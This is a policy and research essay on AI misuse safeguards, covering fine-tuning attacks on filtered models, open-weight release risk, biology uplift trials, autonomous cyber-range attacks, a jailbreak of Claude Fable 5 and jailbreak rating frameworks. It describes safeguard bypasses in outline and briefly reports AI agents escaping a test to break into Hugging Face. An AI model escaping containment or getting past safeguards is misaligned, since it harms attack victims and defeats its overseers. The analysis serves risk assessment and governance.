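Fine-tuning can easily make a model willing to answer again, but teaching it knowledge it never had should be harder. To test this, O'Brien and colleagues trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one model on all the text. For the others, they used software to find documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. The stricter filter removed every such document, about 8 percent of the total. The milder filter passed some of them to a classifier, which kept those it judged harmless. Filtering added less than 1 percent to the computing needed for training.

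The team then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on 305 million tokens of scientific text about the missing subjects, which took 10,000 steps and about 17 hours on two powerful chips. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as the best existing protections could, and they did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles didn't restore the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid the main alternative, circuit breaking, which trains a model to scramble its own internal processing of dangerous material.

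The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the prompt included the abstract. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, so it complements filtering. But an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text defeated every defence they tested, including filtering and circuit breaking together. They note that if the attacker can find the text, the model adds little, because the attacker could read it themselves. That is true of looking up a fact, but less true if the attacker needs help to understand the paper or apply it.

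The experiment is good evidence that filtering works for specialised facts in a small model. It used multiple-choice questions about harmless knowledge related to biological threats, and even the unfiltered model was only trained until it got about half of the standard set right. The experiment couldn't test whether a model hundreds of times larger might work out some of the missing facts from the general biology it keeps.

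Moonshot's experience suggests that filtering training data does less to prevent hacking. The company removed cyber-related data when training Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, but kept general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the new model scored 81.0 percent on the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without these measures. It still did better than Kimi K3. Nobody outside Moonshot has verified the scores, but a modest effect makes sense, given how much hacking and ordinary programming overlap.

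### The case for releasing weights anyway

Open models have large benefits, including some for safety, that give developers reasons to publish weights despite the risk of misuse. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study how filtering works, and UK AISI says that some of its safety research requires access to weights. Users can also keep confidential data on their own machines, and no provider can change or withdraw the model they depend on.

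Competition also lowers prices. Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* reports that the European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90 percent when it moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and OpenAI's Codex to Chinese open-weight models. It also quotes Guillaume Princen, Anthropic's head of international, as saying that open-weight models carry "more risk by definition". Anthropic has a commercial interest in that view because it sells access to closed models, but he is right that developers of closed models keep controls that developers of open-weight models give up.

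Defenders of open models point to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, which hosts many of them. OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that the systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. A critic quoted in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Both points seem right. According to Cybernews, Hugging Face turned to open models because it couldn't get access to closed ones that were capable enough, so restrictions on closed models hindered a company under attack. But Hugging Face also has unusually skilled staff, and few hospitals could have done the same.

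Another argument for openness is that people who can examine a model can find its flaws and fix them. This works better for ordinary software than for guardrails. When a developer publishes an improved version of a model, honest users may install it, but someone who benefits from the flaw will keep the old copy.

Supporters of openness also argue that open models should be judged by how much risk they add to what people can already do, which Narayanan and Kapoor call marginal risk. In 2024 they judged that open models added little risk by automating the search for software flaws, but a substantial amount by making it easier to produce sexual images of people without their consent. Open models were poor at hacking at the time, and the results for Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 are a good reason to revisit the first judgement.

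OpenAI used marginal risk when it released its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) acted as a well-equipped attacker and fine-tuned gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats, with access to a web browser, and for cybersecurity, on hacking puzzles. The resulting model was less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was itself below the level the company calls "High" risk. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) adds that another open model already scored at or near the same level on most of the biology tests.

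This is a much better test than counting refusals, because it accounts for attackers removing them. It has two weaknesses. OpenAI could only use the methods it had in 2025, and better methods may later draw more capability from the same weights, which nobody can recall by then. The comparison with existing models also allows risk to build up gradually. If each release is only 5 percent more dangerous than the best open model before it, ten releases could all pass the test and still make open models 63 percent more dangerous.

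A fixed limit would prevent this. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 combines the two approaches, according to 观察者网's *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a Chinese news article. DeepSeek would test its models without any hosted guardrails for risks from hacking, chemical and biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. After routine evaluation, it could release a model that scores below the best open model. A model that matches or exceeds the best open one would also need an analysis of how close it comes to certain red lines. If it matches the leading models, open or closed, in one of these areas, DeepSeek would keep the weights private unless the analysis showed a sufficient safety margin.

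By the next day the document was gone from DeepSeek's website, and the article relies on copies users had saved. Even under the published version, DeepSeek would have recorded the safety margin internally, so outsiders would have had to trust the company's account of how dangerous the model was.

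## How much does an attacker gain from getting past them?

OpenAI's test of gpt-oss and DeepSeek's withdrawn policy both compared a model with what attackers could already get elsewhere. How much a jailbreak matters depends on the same comparison. It puts the public in no more danger than before if it gives attackers no uplift, but it may save an attacker months of work if it unlocks something no other available tool can do.

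### Three ways to measure uplift

The most direct way to measure uplift is a controlled trial. Researchers randomly divide people into two groups, give one group an AI model and the other only the internet, and compare how many in each complete a task. Random assignment makes it likely that a large difference comes from the model. But a trial takes months, and by the time the results appear, developers have released better models. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use harmless tasks that need similar skills.

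A quicker method is for experts to grade a model's answers, or plans that people wrote with its help, on whether they would work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) notes that most public studies with human participants have tested planning and information-gathering on paper. A beginner may still be unable to carry out a plan that an expert rates highly. Grades also don't measure uplift unless the experts grade plans that people made without the model too. Anthropic made this criticism of GAO's covert test.

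In a simulated task, testers give the model a job, such as breaking into a mock network, and record how far it gets. They can easily repeat this with every new model. However, the task measures what the model can do alone, so testers have to infer how much a person would gain from using it. Mock networks are also usually easier to attack than real ones.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong and colleagues ran the largest public trial of this kind from June to August 2025, in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet with AI tools blocked. The models ran without safety classifiers, so the trial measured what a novice gains once that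 guardrail is removed.

Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together model reverse genetics, the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

The main measure, which the team registered in advance, was completion of the three core tasks. Four people with AI managed it (5.2 percent), compared with five people without (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two success rates, called the risk ratio, is

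$$RR = \frac{4/77}{5/76} \approx 0.79$$

A ratio of 1 would mean AI made no difference. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to more than doubling it.

The interval is so wide because very few people finished. When the team planned the trial, it assumed success rates of 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12 percent without AI and 27 percent with it. Novices found the work much harder than either set of numbers implied, with or without AI. Because only 6.6 percent of the internet group succeeded, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12 percent. It had a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling,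 which would have raised the rate to about 17 percent. The confidence interval still includes the relative gain predicted in the survey, which was a little more than double.

Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they hadn't planned. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that it helped at all. This estimate is probably a better guide to the size of the effect than the main result, although an analysis added after seeing the data deserves less trust than one registered in advance.

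Other results also suggest a modest benefit. The AI group did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the team tracked and succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Those six days would count as uplift under Clymer and colleagues' model, described earlier.

The models helped much less with assembling DNA. They often suggested the wrong sequences and materials, and beginners had trouble getting accurate answers from them. People with AI ordered their first materials sooner but were no more likely to order the right ones. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, probably because video is better than text for showing how to handle cells. People who used the models more were no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

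The trial's funders included the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum also had a representative on the advisory board. Hong and colleagues say the funders advised on the design but had no authority over it. The advance registration and blind assessment also made it hard to bias the main result.

### Trained people and newer models

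The trial can't settle how much AI helps trained people. Hong and colleagues suggest that experts can recognise a wrong answer and know what to ask next, while beginners often can't. A lack of manual skills also held the novices back, and trained people already have those skills.

Suppose a project succeeds only if someone has the laboratory skill, with probability $h$, and gets the design right, with probability $d$. The chance of success is then

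$$p = h \times d$$

Suppose also that an AI model raises $d$ from 0.2 to 0.5. A novice with $h = 0.1$ goes from a 2 percent chance of success to 5 percent, a gain that a trial with 153 people would probably miss. A trained biologist with $h = 0.8$ goes from 16 to 40 percent. The relative gain is the same, but AI adds eight times as many successes per hundred attempts by biologists as by novices. (These figures are invented, and the total harm would also depend on how many people in each group tried.)

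Anthropic's judgement of its own model fits this pattern. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company concluded that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers but hadn't crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Outsiders can't check this judgement as easily as a registered trial, and it warrants the same caution as the company's threat reports.

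Anthropic's biology classifiers mainly target novices, with good reason. Novices are far more numerous than trained people, and blocking professional biology would obstruct a great deal of medicine. But if trained people gain the most, the classifiers do least about the users who are most worrying by Anthropic's own assessment.

The trial is also a poor guide to newer models. Most of it took place before GPT-5 came out, and developers have released several generations of models since. Better models could avoid the mistakes with DNA sequences, and Hong and colleagues mention specialised biology software that already makes fewer of them. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

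Participants also didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or combine the separate tasks into one continuous process, as they would in a real project. These omissions could bias the result in either direction. AI might help someone find a supplier, which would add to its uplift. But the supplier might refuse to sell to them, and then good advice on growing cells wouldn't help.

### Simulated attacks on company networks

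Testing what AI adds to hacking is easier, because the model can carry out the attack itself. AISI tests this on cyber ranges, simulated networks built for attack exercises. The best known is "The Last Ones", the 32-step exercise on which Kimi K3 did much worse than the leading American models. AISI announced in April 2026 that a model had completed it for the first time.

| Month (2026) | Model | Exercise | Completed attempts |
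|---|---|---|---|
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 |
| May | GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 |
| May | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 |
| December | GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | none |
| December | GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 of 11 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 of 12 |

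AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that in April, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It was still improving when it reached AISI's computing limit, so an attacker with more money might get further. It failed "Cooling Tower", an exercise on industrial control systems, but by May AISI had seen a newer version complete that one too.

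The Last Ones leaves out most of what protects a well-run company. The model starts inside the network, so it doesn't have to break in. Nobody is watching for intruders, and the model pays no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. Suppose defenders had a 5 percent chance of stopping the attack at each of the 32 steps. If the steps were independent, the chance of getting past the defenders every time would be

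$$0.95^{32} \approx 0.19$$

A model that completed 60 percent of its attempts without defenders would then complete about 12 percent. But a real attacker might need far fewer steps, and could try many companies until one failed to notice the attack.

AISI built Zero Energy to be more realistic. The range imitates the network of a fictional research company, with automated protection on its computers and no deliberate way in. The models had to take control of the research systems, starting without a password. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that a successful attack typically cost \$168 and took 15.4 hours with GPT-6.2 Astra, and cost \$429 and took 42.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do in its earlier exercises.

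Twelve successes out of twelve is impressive, but with so few attempts the true success rate could be as low as about 78 percent. The test also had flaws. Mathur explains in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a configuration error let the models reach internal systems that AISI had meant them to break into first. The range had no security team to respond to alarms, one standard Windows protection was off, and the software lacked recent security updates. It also had no cloud services, which most real companies rely on.

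Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) therefore cautions against treating the result as proof that AI can break into any well-protected organisation. But he thinks it is possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

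AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test of models with their cyber safeguards switched off, so the results show roughly what capabilities a complete jailbreak would unlock. AISI didn't measure how much the models could help a human attacker, but a person with no hacking skills could probably do at least as much with a model as it did alone. An expert, who could perhaps have broken in anyway, would mainly save time and money.

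The gain also depends on which other models the attacker can use. GPT-5.6 Sol had been one of the strongest models on The Last Ones but failed Zero Energy every time, so an attacker who could use only that older model would gain a great deal by jailbreaking Astra. That gain may not last long, since Haigh expects open-weight models to reach a similar level during 2027.

### The Fable 5 suspension

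In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed over a jailbreak that, according to Anthropic, gave attackers almost nothing. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. As with the later 5.1 versions, Fable was for the public, while only a few trusted partners could use the less restricted Mythos, for defensive security work.

Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, found a way to prompt Fable to identify several software flaws. In one case, Fable also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, links this work to the government's decision to act.

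On 12 June, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on both models. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* explains that the order barred all foreign nationals from using them, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. The order took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone, including Americans.

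In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique had exposed no ability unique to its new model. The company tested older and weaker models, and several, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model tested, even Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. In Anthropic's view, the technique had got through only the classifiers' safety margin, the probably harmless requests they block as a precaution, and had obtained help with routine defensive work.

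The government evidently took the bypass much more seriously. It acted three days after the release and lifted the controls only after Anthropic had added a guardrail against the technique. Its caution is defensible, since Anthropic itself says the unguarded model finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Once officials learned that someone had partly defeated the guardrails, they couldn't be sure the next attempt would produce only routine work.

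Anthropic also understates the work a little by calling it routine. Its July list of what Fable's classifiers should block classes writing exploits as high-risk dual use. So the Amazon researchers did obtain at least one thing the guardrails were supposed to block.

But Anthropic has the stronger argument about uplift, if its tests were sound. An attacker gains little from tricking Fable into writing something that Haiku would also write. Anthropic named the models it tested but published no success rates, so outsiders can't tell whether Fable found the flaws more reliably or with less help. The company also had an obvious interest in the result while its main product was offline.

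The government let a group of US organisations use Mythos again from 26 June and lifted the export controls on 30 June, and Fable was back online worldwide the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome "a fragile truce". By then Anthropic had trained a stricter classifier that it said blocked the technique more than 99 percent of the time. It reported that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the same Commerce Department, had tested the old and new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong.

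The stricter classifier also flagged more harmless requests during ordinary programming. It may stop more dangerous variants of the technique, and it helped to get the model back online. But if Anthropic was right that weaker models already offered the same help, blocking this jailbreak prevented almost no harm, so by the rule given earlier, hardly any false alarms were worth accepting.

### Rating how serious a jailbreak is

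Anthropic complained that governments had no agreed standard for when to act on a jailbreak. In July, it published a draft scale for cyber jailbreaks that it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The scale starts with capability gain, which is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. A jailbreak that scores zero on this gets the lowest rating, whatever its other scores.

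Anthropic illustrated the idea with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped someone find the flaw just before then would have been severe, because no other tool could find it. The same jailbreak would score zero today, because every standard scanner detects the flaw.

The Frontier Model Forum released its own Jailbreak Rating Framework in November 2026. Kumari reports in *Explained* that the Forum invited comments on this first version until 21 December. The framework gives each jailbreak four scores from 0 to 3, which Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes in detail. Two measure its severity, and two measure how likely someone is to find and use it. Together the scores produce a rating from low to critical, but the score for capability gain limits how much the other three can count.

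Under this framework, the Fable 5 bypass might score as follows:

| Score | Meaning of 0 | Meaning of 3 | Fable 5 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | No better than existing tools or models | About as capable as the model without safeguards | 0 |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target only | Works for unrelated kinds of attack | 1 |
| Ease of deployment | Needs a highly skilled person to steer it | A novice can start an automated attack | 1 or 2 |
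| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 1 or 2 |

The zero for capability gain follows from Anthropic's comparison with weaker models. The other scores are rough estimates. The technique revealed several flaws, but nothing suggests that it worked for unrelated kinds of attack. Professional researchers found it within days of the release, so it can't have been extremely hard to discover. With no capability gain, these scores hardly affect the rating, and the jailbreak that led to a worldwide shutdown would get the lowest one. The Forum stresses that a jailbreak with a zero isn't necessarily harmless, and that the score means only that a company should deal with it through its ordinary policies.

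If Fable found the flaws faster or more reliably than weaker models, the capability gain might be 1, and the final rating could be a little higher. A high or critical rating would require much stronger evidence of uplift.

This result suits Anthropic, which helped shape the approach. It helped found the Forum, and its July draft used almost the same four criteria. Tom's Hardware calls the two documents "strikingly similar" but couldn't confirm whether Anthropic worked on the Forum's version. That connection is a good reason to have someone other than the affected company score capability gain, but not a reason to reject the framework, since an attacker's alternatives clearly affect how dangerous a jailbreak is.

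The framework also makes each company's rating depend on its competitors' guardrails. If a rival released a model that wrote the same exploits on request, the rating for a jailbreak of Fable could drop to zero even though Fable hadn't changed. That rating would accurately measure the attacker's gain. But if every company treated its own failures as minor because the others had failed too, none of them would have much reason to improve.

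Capability gain also takes time to measure. Anthropic compared Fable with at least eight other models in a review of about two weeks, while the government acted within three days of the release. A provisional score, given before such a comparison is finished, would have to assume how large the gain is. Assuming no gain would leave a dangerous jailbreak open during the tests, but assuming a large one could lead to everyone losing a useful model, as happened in June.

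A universal jailbreak for GPT-6.2 Astra would be much easier to score. Given the results on Zero Energy, it would probably score 3 for capability gain today. If open-weight models reach the same level in 2027, as Haigh expects, the jailbreak's score would fall to 0, even if many companies still hadn't secured their networks against such attacks.

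## Who decides whether guardrails are good enough, and by what standard?

The developer usually decides whether a model's guardrails are good enough for release. Governments test some models, and a few governments can order changes. But officials and developers use different standards, so a model can pass one and fail another on the same test results.

### Four standards applied to one model

Suppose 20 groups a year seriously try to carry out a chemical attack. With existing tools, each has a 1 percent chance of becoming able to do it, and a new AI model without guardrails would raise that to 3 percent. Testers find a universal jailbreak for the model after spending \$60,000, which only one group in ten could afford. Police and chemical suppliers stop three-quarters of the groups that become able to attack. An attack does \$1 billion in damage on average, and the model is worth \$2 billion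 a year to its honest users. (All these figures are invented.)

| Standard | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No bypass: nobody can get past the guardrails | The testers did | Fails |
| Cost: a bypass costs more than the likely attacker can pay | \$60,000, when the likely attacker has under \$30,000 | Passes |
| Added risk: the model adds no significant risk beyond existing means | A fifth more groups become able to attack | Fails |
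| Acceptable risk: the remaining risk is acceptable after counting outside defences and benefits | \$10 million a year in expected damage, \$2 billion in benefits | Passes |

The added-risk result comes from comparing the model with existing tools, which make 0.2 groups a year able to attack. The two groups that can afford the jailbreak each gain 2 percentage points, so the model adds

$$20 \times 0.1 \times (0.03 - 0.01) = 0.04$$

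groups a year. Outside defences stop three-quarters of those, which leaves 0.01 extra attacks a year, or \$10 million in expected damage.

These results can change without any change to the guardrails. If the weapon were a pandemic agent that did \$1 trillion in damage, the expected damage would be \$10 billion a year, and the model would fail the acceptable-risk standard. If someone published the jailbreak, a bypass would cost almost nothing, and the model would fail the cost standard. If a rival released an unguarded model that was just as helpful, the first model would pass the added-risk standard, even though the public would be in more danger.

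Officials have come closest to applying the no-bypass standard. The US Commerce Department restricted Claude Fable 5 after a partial bypass, and GAO's covert testers needed only one usable plan from each chatbot. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested up to late 2025, so a government that applied this standard consistently would have had to ban them all. AISI's figures in hours and FAR.AI's estimates in dollars are more useful for the cost standard. OpenAI applied the added-risk standard when it released the weights of gpt-oss.

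The acceptable-risk standard is the most complete, and we would want a regulator to use it for most products. It also depends on the most guesswork. Nobody has good figures for the number of attackers or the share that police would stop, and the benefits a developer counts include its own revenue.

### How developers link abilities to protections

Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy that names dangerous abilities and the protections a model needs once it has them. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), two of the four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the threshold for known weapons, CB-1, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and use it to catastrophic effect.

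CB-2 covers new weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. A model crosses this threshold if a well-funded team could use it in place of one of the world's few leading specialists (Anthropic suggests there are hundreds). The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023. Fixing the baseline avoids a weakness of the added-risk standard, under which a rival's new release can make the threshold harder to cross.

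According to *CB Threat Models*, hugobowne's notes on Anthropic's policy, the company judged that Claude Mythos Preview had probably crossed CB-1. In June 2026 it concluded that the later Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2. For CB-1, Anthropic promises classifiers at least as robust as its original ones, vetted access, red-teaming and monitoring for new jailbreaks. It also expects to meet the standard it recommends for the whole industry, which is to make a strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe.

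For CB-2, Anthropic recommends that the industry make models that even well-resourced attackers are unlikely to jailbreak reliably. Its own, less demanding plan is to apply protections at least as strong as those for CB-1 to a wider range of uses and to advise policymakers on the most likely threats. It doesn't say that it expects to meet the industry recommendation.

Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold is also difficult. Anthropic (2026) describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests, so the company can't argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests isn't enough to show that the risk is high. Laboratory trials are too slow to settle the question. Anthropic has therefore added protections whenever it couldn't rule out that a model needed them.

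OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the company from releasing a model with "High" capability until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A model with "Critical" capability also needs safeguards during development. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and write working exploits for them without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target given only a general goal.

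GPT-6 Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at this level. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing exploits for known flaws. The company worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built another test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate tests led by experts, it took control of a computer through a well-protected browser and gained full control of an operating system from an ordinary user's account.

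On 1 September 2026, OpenAI declared that Astra was Critical and that its safeguards were sufficient, and it released the model two days later. The announcement included Astra's refusal rate on the company's own jailbreak tests, but not the rate that would have stopped the release. Nor can we compare the decision with Anthropic's policy, since none of Anthropic's four thresholds is specifically about cyberattacks. (The other two concern sabotage by AI systems and the automation of research.)

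### When developers judge themselves

At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends what protections a model needs. The company's leaders can accept or reject the advice, and a board committee oversees them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and a "responsible scaling officer" make the final decision. They need explicit approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust only if their case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. The trustees have no financial stake in the company.

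These people know the models better than anyone outside, but their companies lose money whenever they delay a release. The companies sometimes delay anyway. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) lists GPT-6.1 Astra among the models the company has held back to meet its safety standards. Still, outsiders learn about such decisions mainly from the company, and they can rarely check the cases in which it went ahead.

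A developer can also change its own rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its protections kept the risk below acceptable levels. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026. The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* explains that, under the new policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI made a similar exception in April 2025, saying it would consider releasing a critical-risk model if a rival had already released one.

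Anthropic argues that if careful companies pause while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. It adds that one company may be unable to achieve some of the strictest protections without help from governments. Anthropic can still pause, as it clarified in an April update, but it no longer promises to.

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi credits Anthropic with admitting the change but argues that the company broke promises people had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another. In a second post, thezvi says that a policy its author can rewrite at any time rests mainly on trust.

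Anthropic is probably right that a pause by one company might not make the world safer. That argument is a much weaker excuse for poor guardrails against misuse, because Anthropic's latest classifiers cost little to run and a company can keep using them no matter what its rivals do. Anthropic's new policy keeps the CB-1 protections regardless of what competitors do.

Outside reviewers could reduce the conflict of interest. Anthropic requires them to have no financial interest in the company and lets them publish their criticisms. But it guarantees a full review only when a risk report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and leaves too much out of its public version for readers to judge it. The trust can also request a review.

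In November 2026 it became unclear whether the first condition held. In *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, the newsletter writer Zinner (2026) quotes a stock-market filing in which Anthropic determined that it had met the research threshold, based on the models it expected to build. In a system card dated one day earlier, the company had concluded, with some uncertainty, that its newest model, Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold. Because the review rule applies to models, Anthropic could argue that it doesn't have to commission a review yet.

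Anthropic also grades its own progress on guardrails. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met a goal to build a method that finds jailbreaks at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined, based on a comparison using its biological weapons classifiers. If the result is right, the method is a real improvement in testing. An outside team could confirm it by running both the method and a bug bounty on a model that neither had been used on before.

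### What a safety case must show

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. In a safety case for misuse, the developer has to specify the attackers and the harm, because guardrails that stop a student may not stop a state laboratory. The developer then has to show how much the model would help those attackers without guardrails, how much time and money they would need to get past the guardrails, and how much risk would remain. The developer also needs a plan for finding and fixing new jailbreaks before the risk rises above an acceptable level.

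Red-teaming supplies only part of this evidence. In the invented chemical attack case, it produced the \$60,000 figure but not the number of groups, the uplift or the share that police would stop. If 200 groups a year tried instead of 20, the expected damage would rise tenfold, to \$100 million, even though the red-teaming results would be the same. A critic should look hardest at the assumptions that the developer never tested.

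OpenAI has begun to introduce safety cases, but it calls them "an aspirational north star", according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, and concedes that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines it published in September cover only one stage of training, where the main worry is that an AI agent will escape its test environment, so they do little to show that a released model resists misuse.

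Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" for safety, which amounts to a safety case. It thinks third parties should ideally decide which developers must make this argument and whether it is adequate. Neither company has yet given an outside body the power to stop a release.

### Who checks from outside?

AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test guardrails directly, but AISI is not a regulator and relies on developers for early access. Government tests also don't always cover guardrails. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI planned to ask government agencies and independent groups to evaluate its hacking ability, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026). Such a test can show how much damage a jailbreak might do, but it doesn't measure how hard a jailbreak would be to find.

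The European Commission has the strongest legal powers. Under the EU's AI Act, it can demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model or appoint experts to do so, and order the developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine the developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers took effect in August 2026. But developers still do the routine testing, since the Act requires those with the most capable models to run their own adversarial tests.

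American state laws depend more on disclosure. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, require developers of the most advanced models to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. The public can then compare a company's conduct with its promises, but neither law has state officials test the models for jailbreaks. Companies may also write separate documents for regulators, as OpenAI did with its *Frontier Governance Framework* for the Californian and European rules. OpenAI notes that its *Preparedness Framework* may define catastrophic risk differently.

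In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee at each company. The accord is voluntary and not enforceable in court. An auditor also doesn't need to try any jailbreaks to confirm that a company followed its procedures. Anthropic's policy, for example, includes a yearly outside review of procedures, not results.

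In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic, which he heads, has started working with embedded evaluators. These are outsiders with access like an employee's, so they could test guardrails much more thoroughly than an auditor who reads documents. Amodei wants a law to require such evaluators, along with testing and auditing.

Congress may consider something similar. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested GAO's covert test, will chair the Senate's homeland security committee when the new Congress begins in January, and WFTV (2026) reports that one of her first hearings will cover AI risks. She has also raised the possibility of mandatory testing before release, according to Homeland Security News Wire. GAO's covert test did measure resistance to misuse. A law could make such tests routine and let testers share their prompts with developers in confidence, so that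 developers could fix the problems found.

### Defences outside the model

A model's guardrails can't stop people who use another tool, but outside defences can. In the invented chemical attack case, police and suppliers stop 75 percent of capable groups, which leaves 0.06 attacks a year from existing tools and the new model combined. Perfect guardrails on the model would reduce that to 0.05. If police and suppliers stopped 95 percent of capable groups instead, the total would fall to 0.012, even with the jailbreak still working.

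Companies that make synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences and verify who is buying. Many large suppliers do this voluntarily through the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, but a buyer can look for one that doesn't. A US framework from 2024 covered only buyers with federal research money, and a May 2025 executive order told officials to revise or replace it. The checks cost money, so a supplier that skips them can charge less. A legal requirement for every supplier would remove that advantage.

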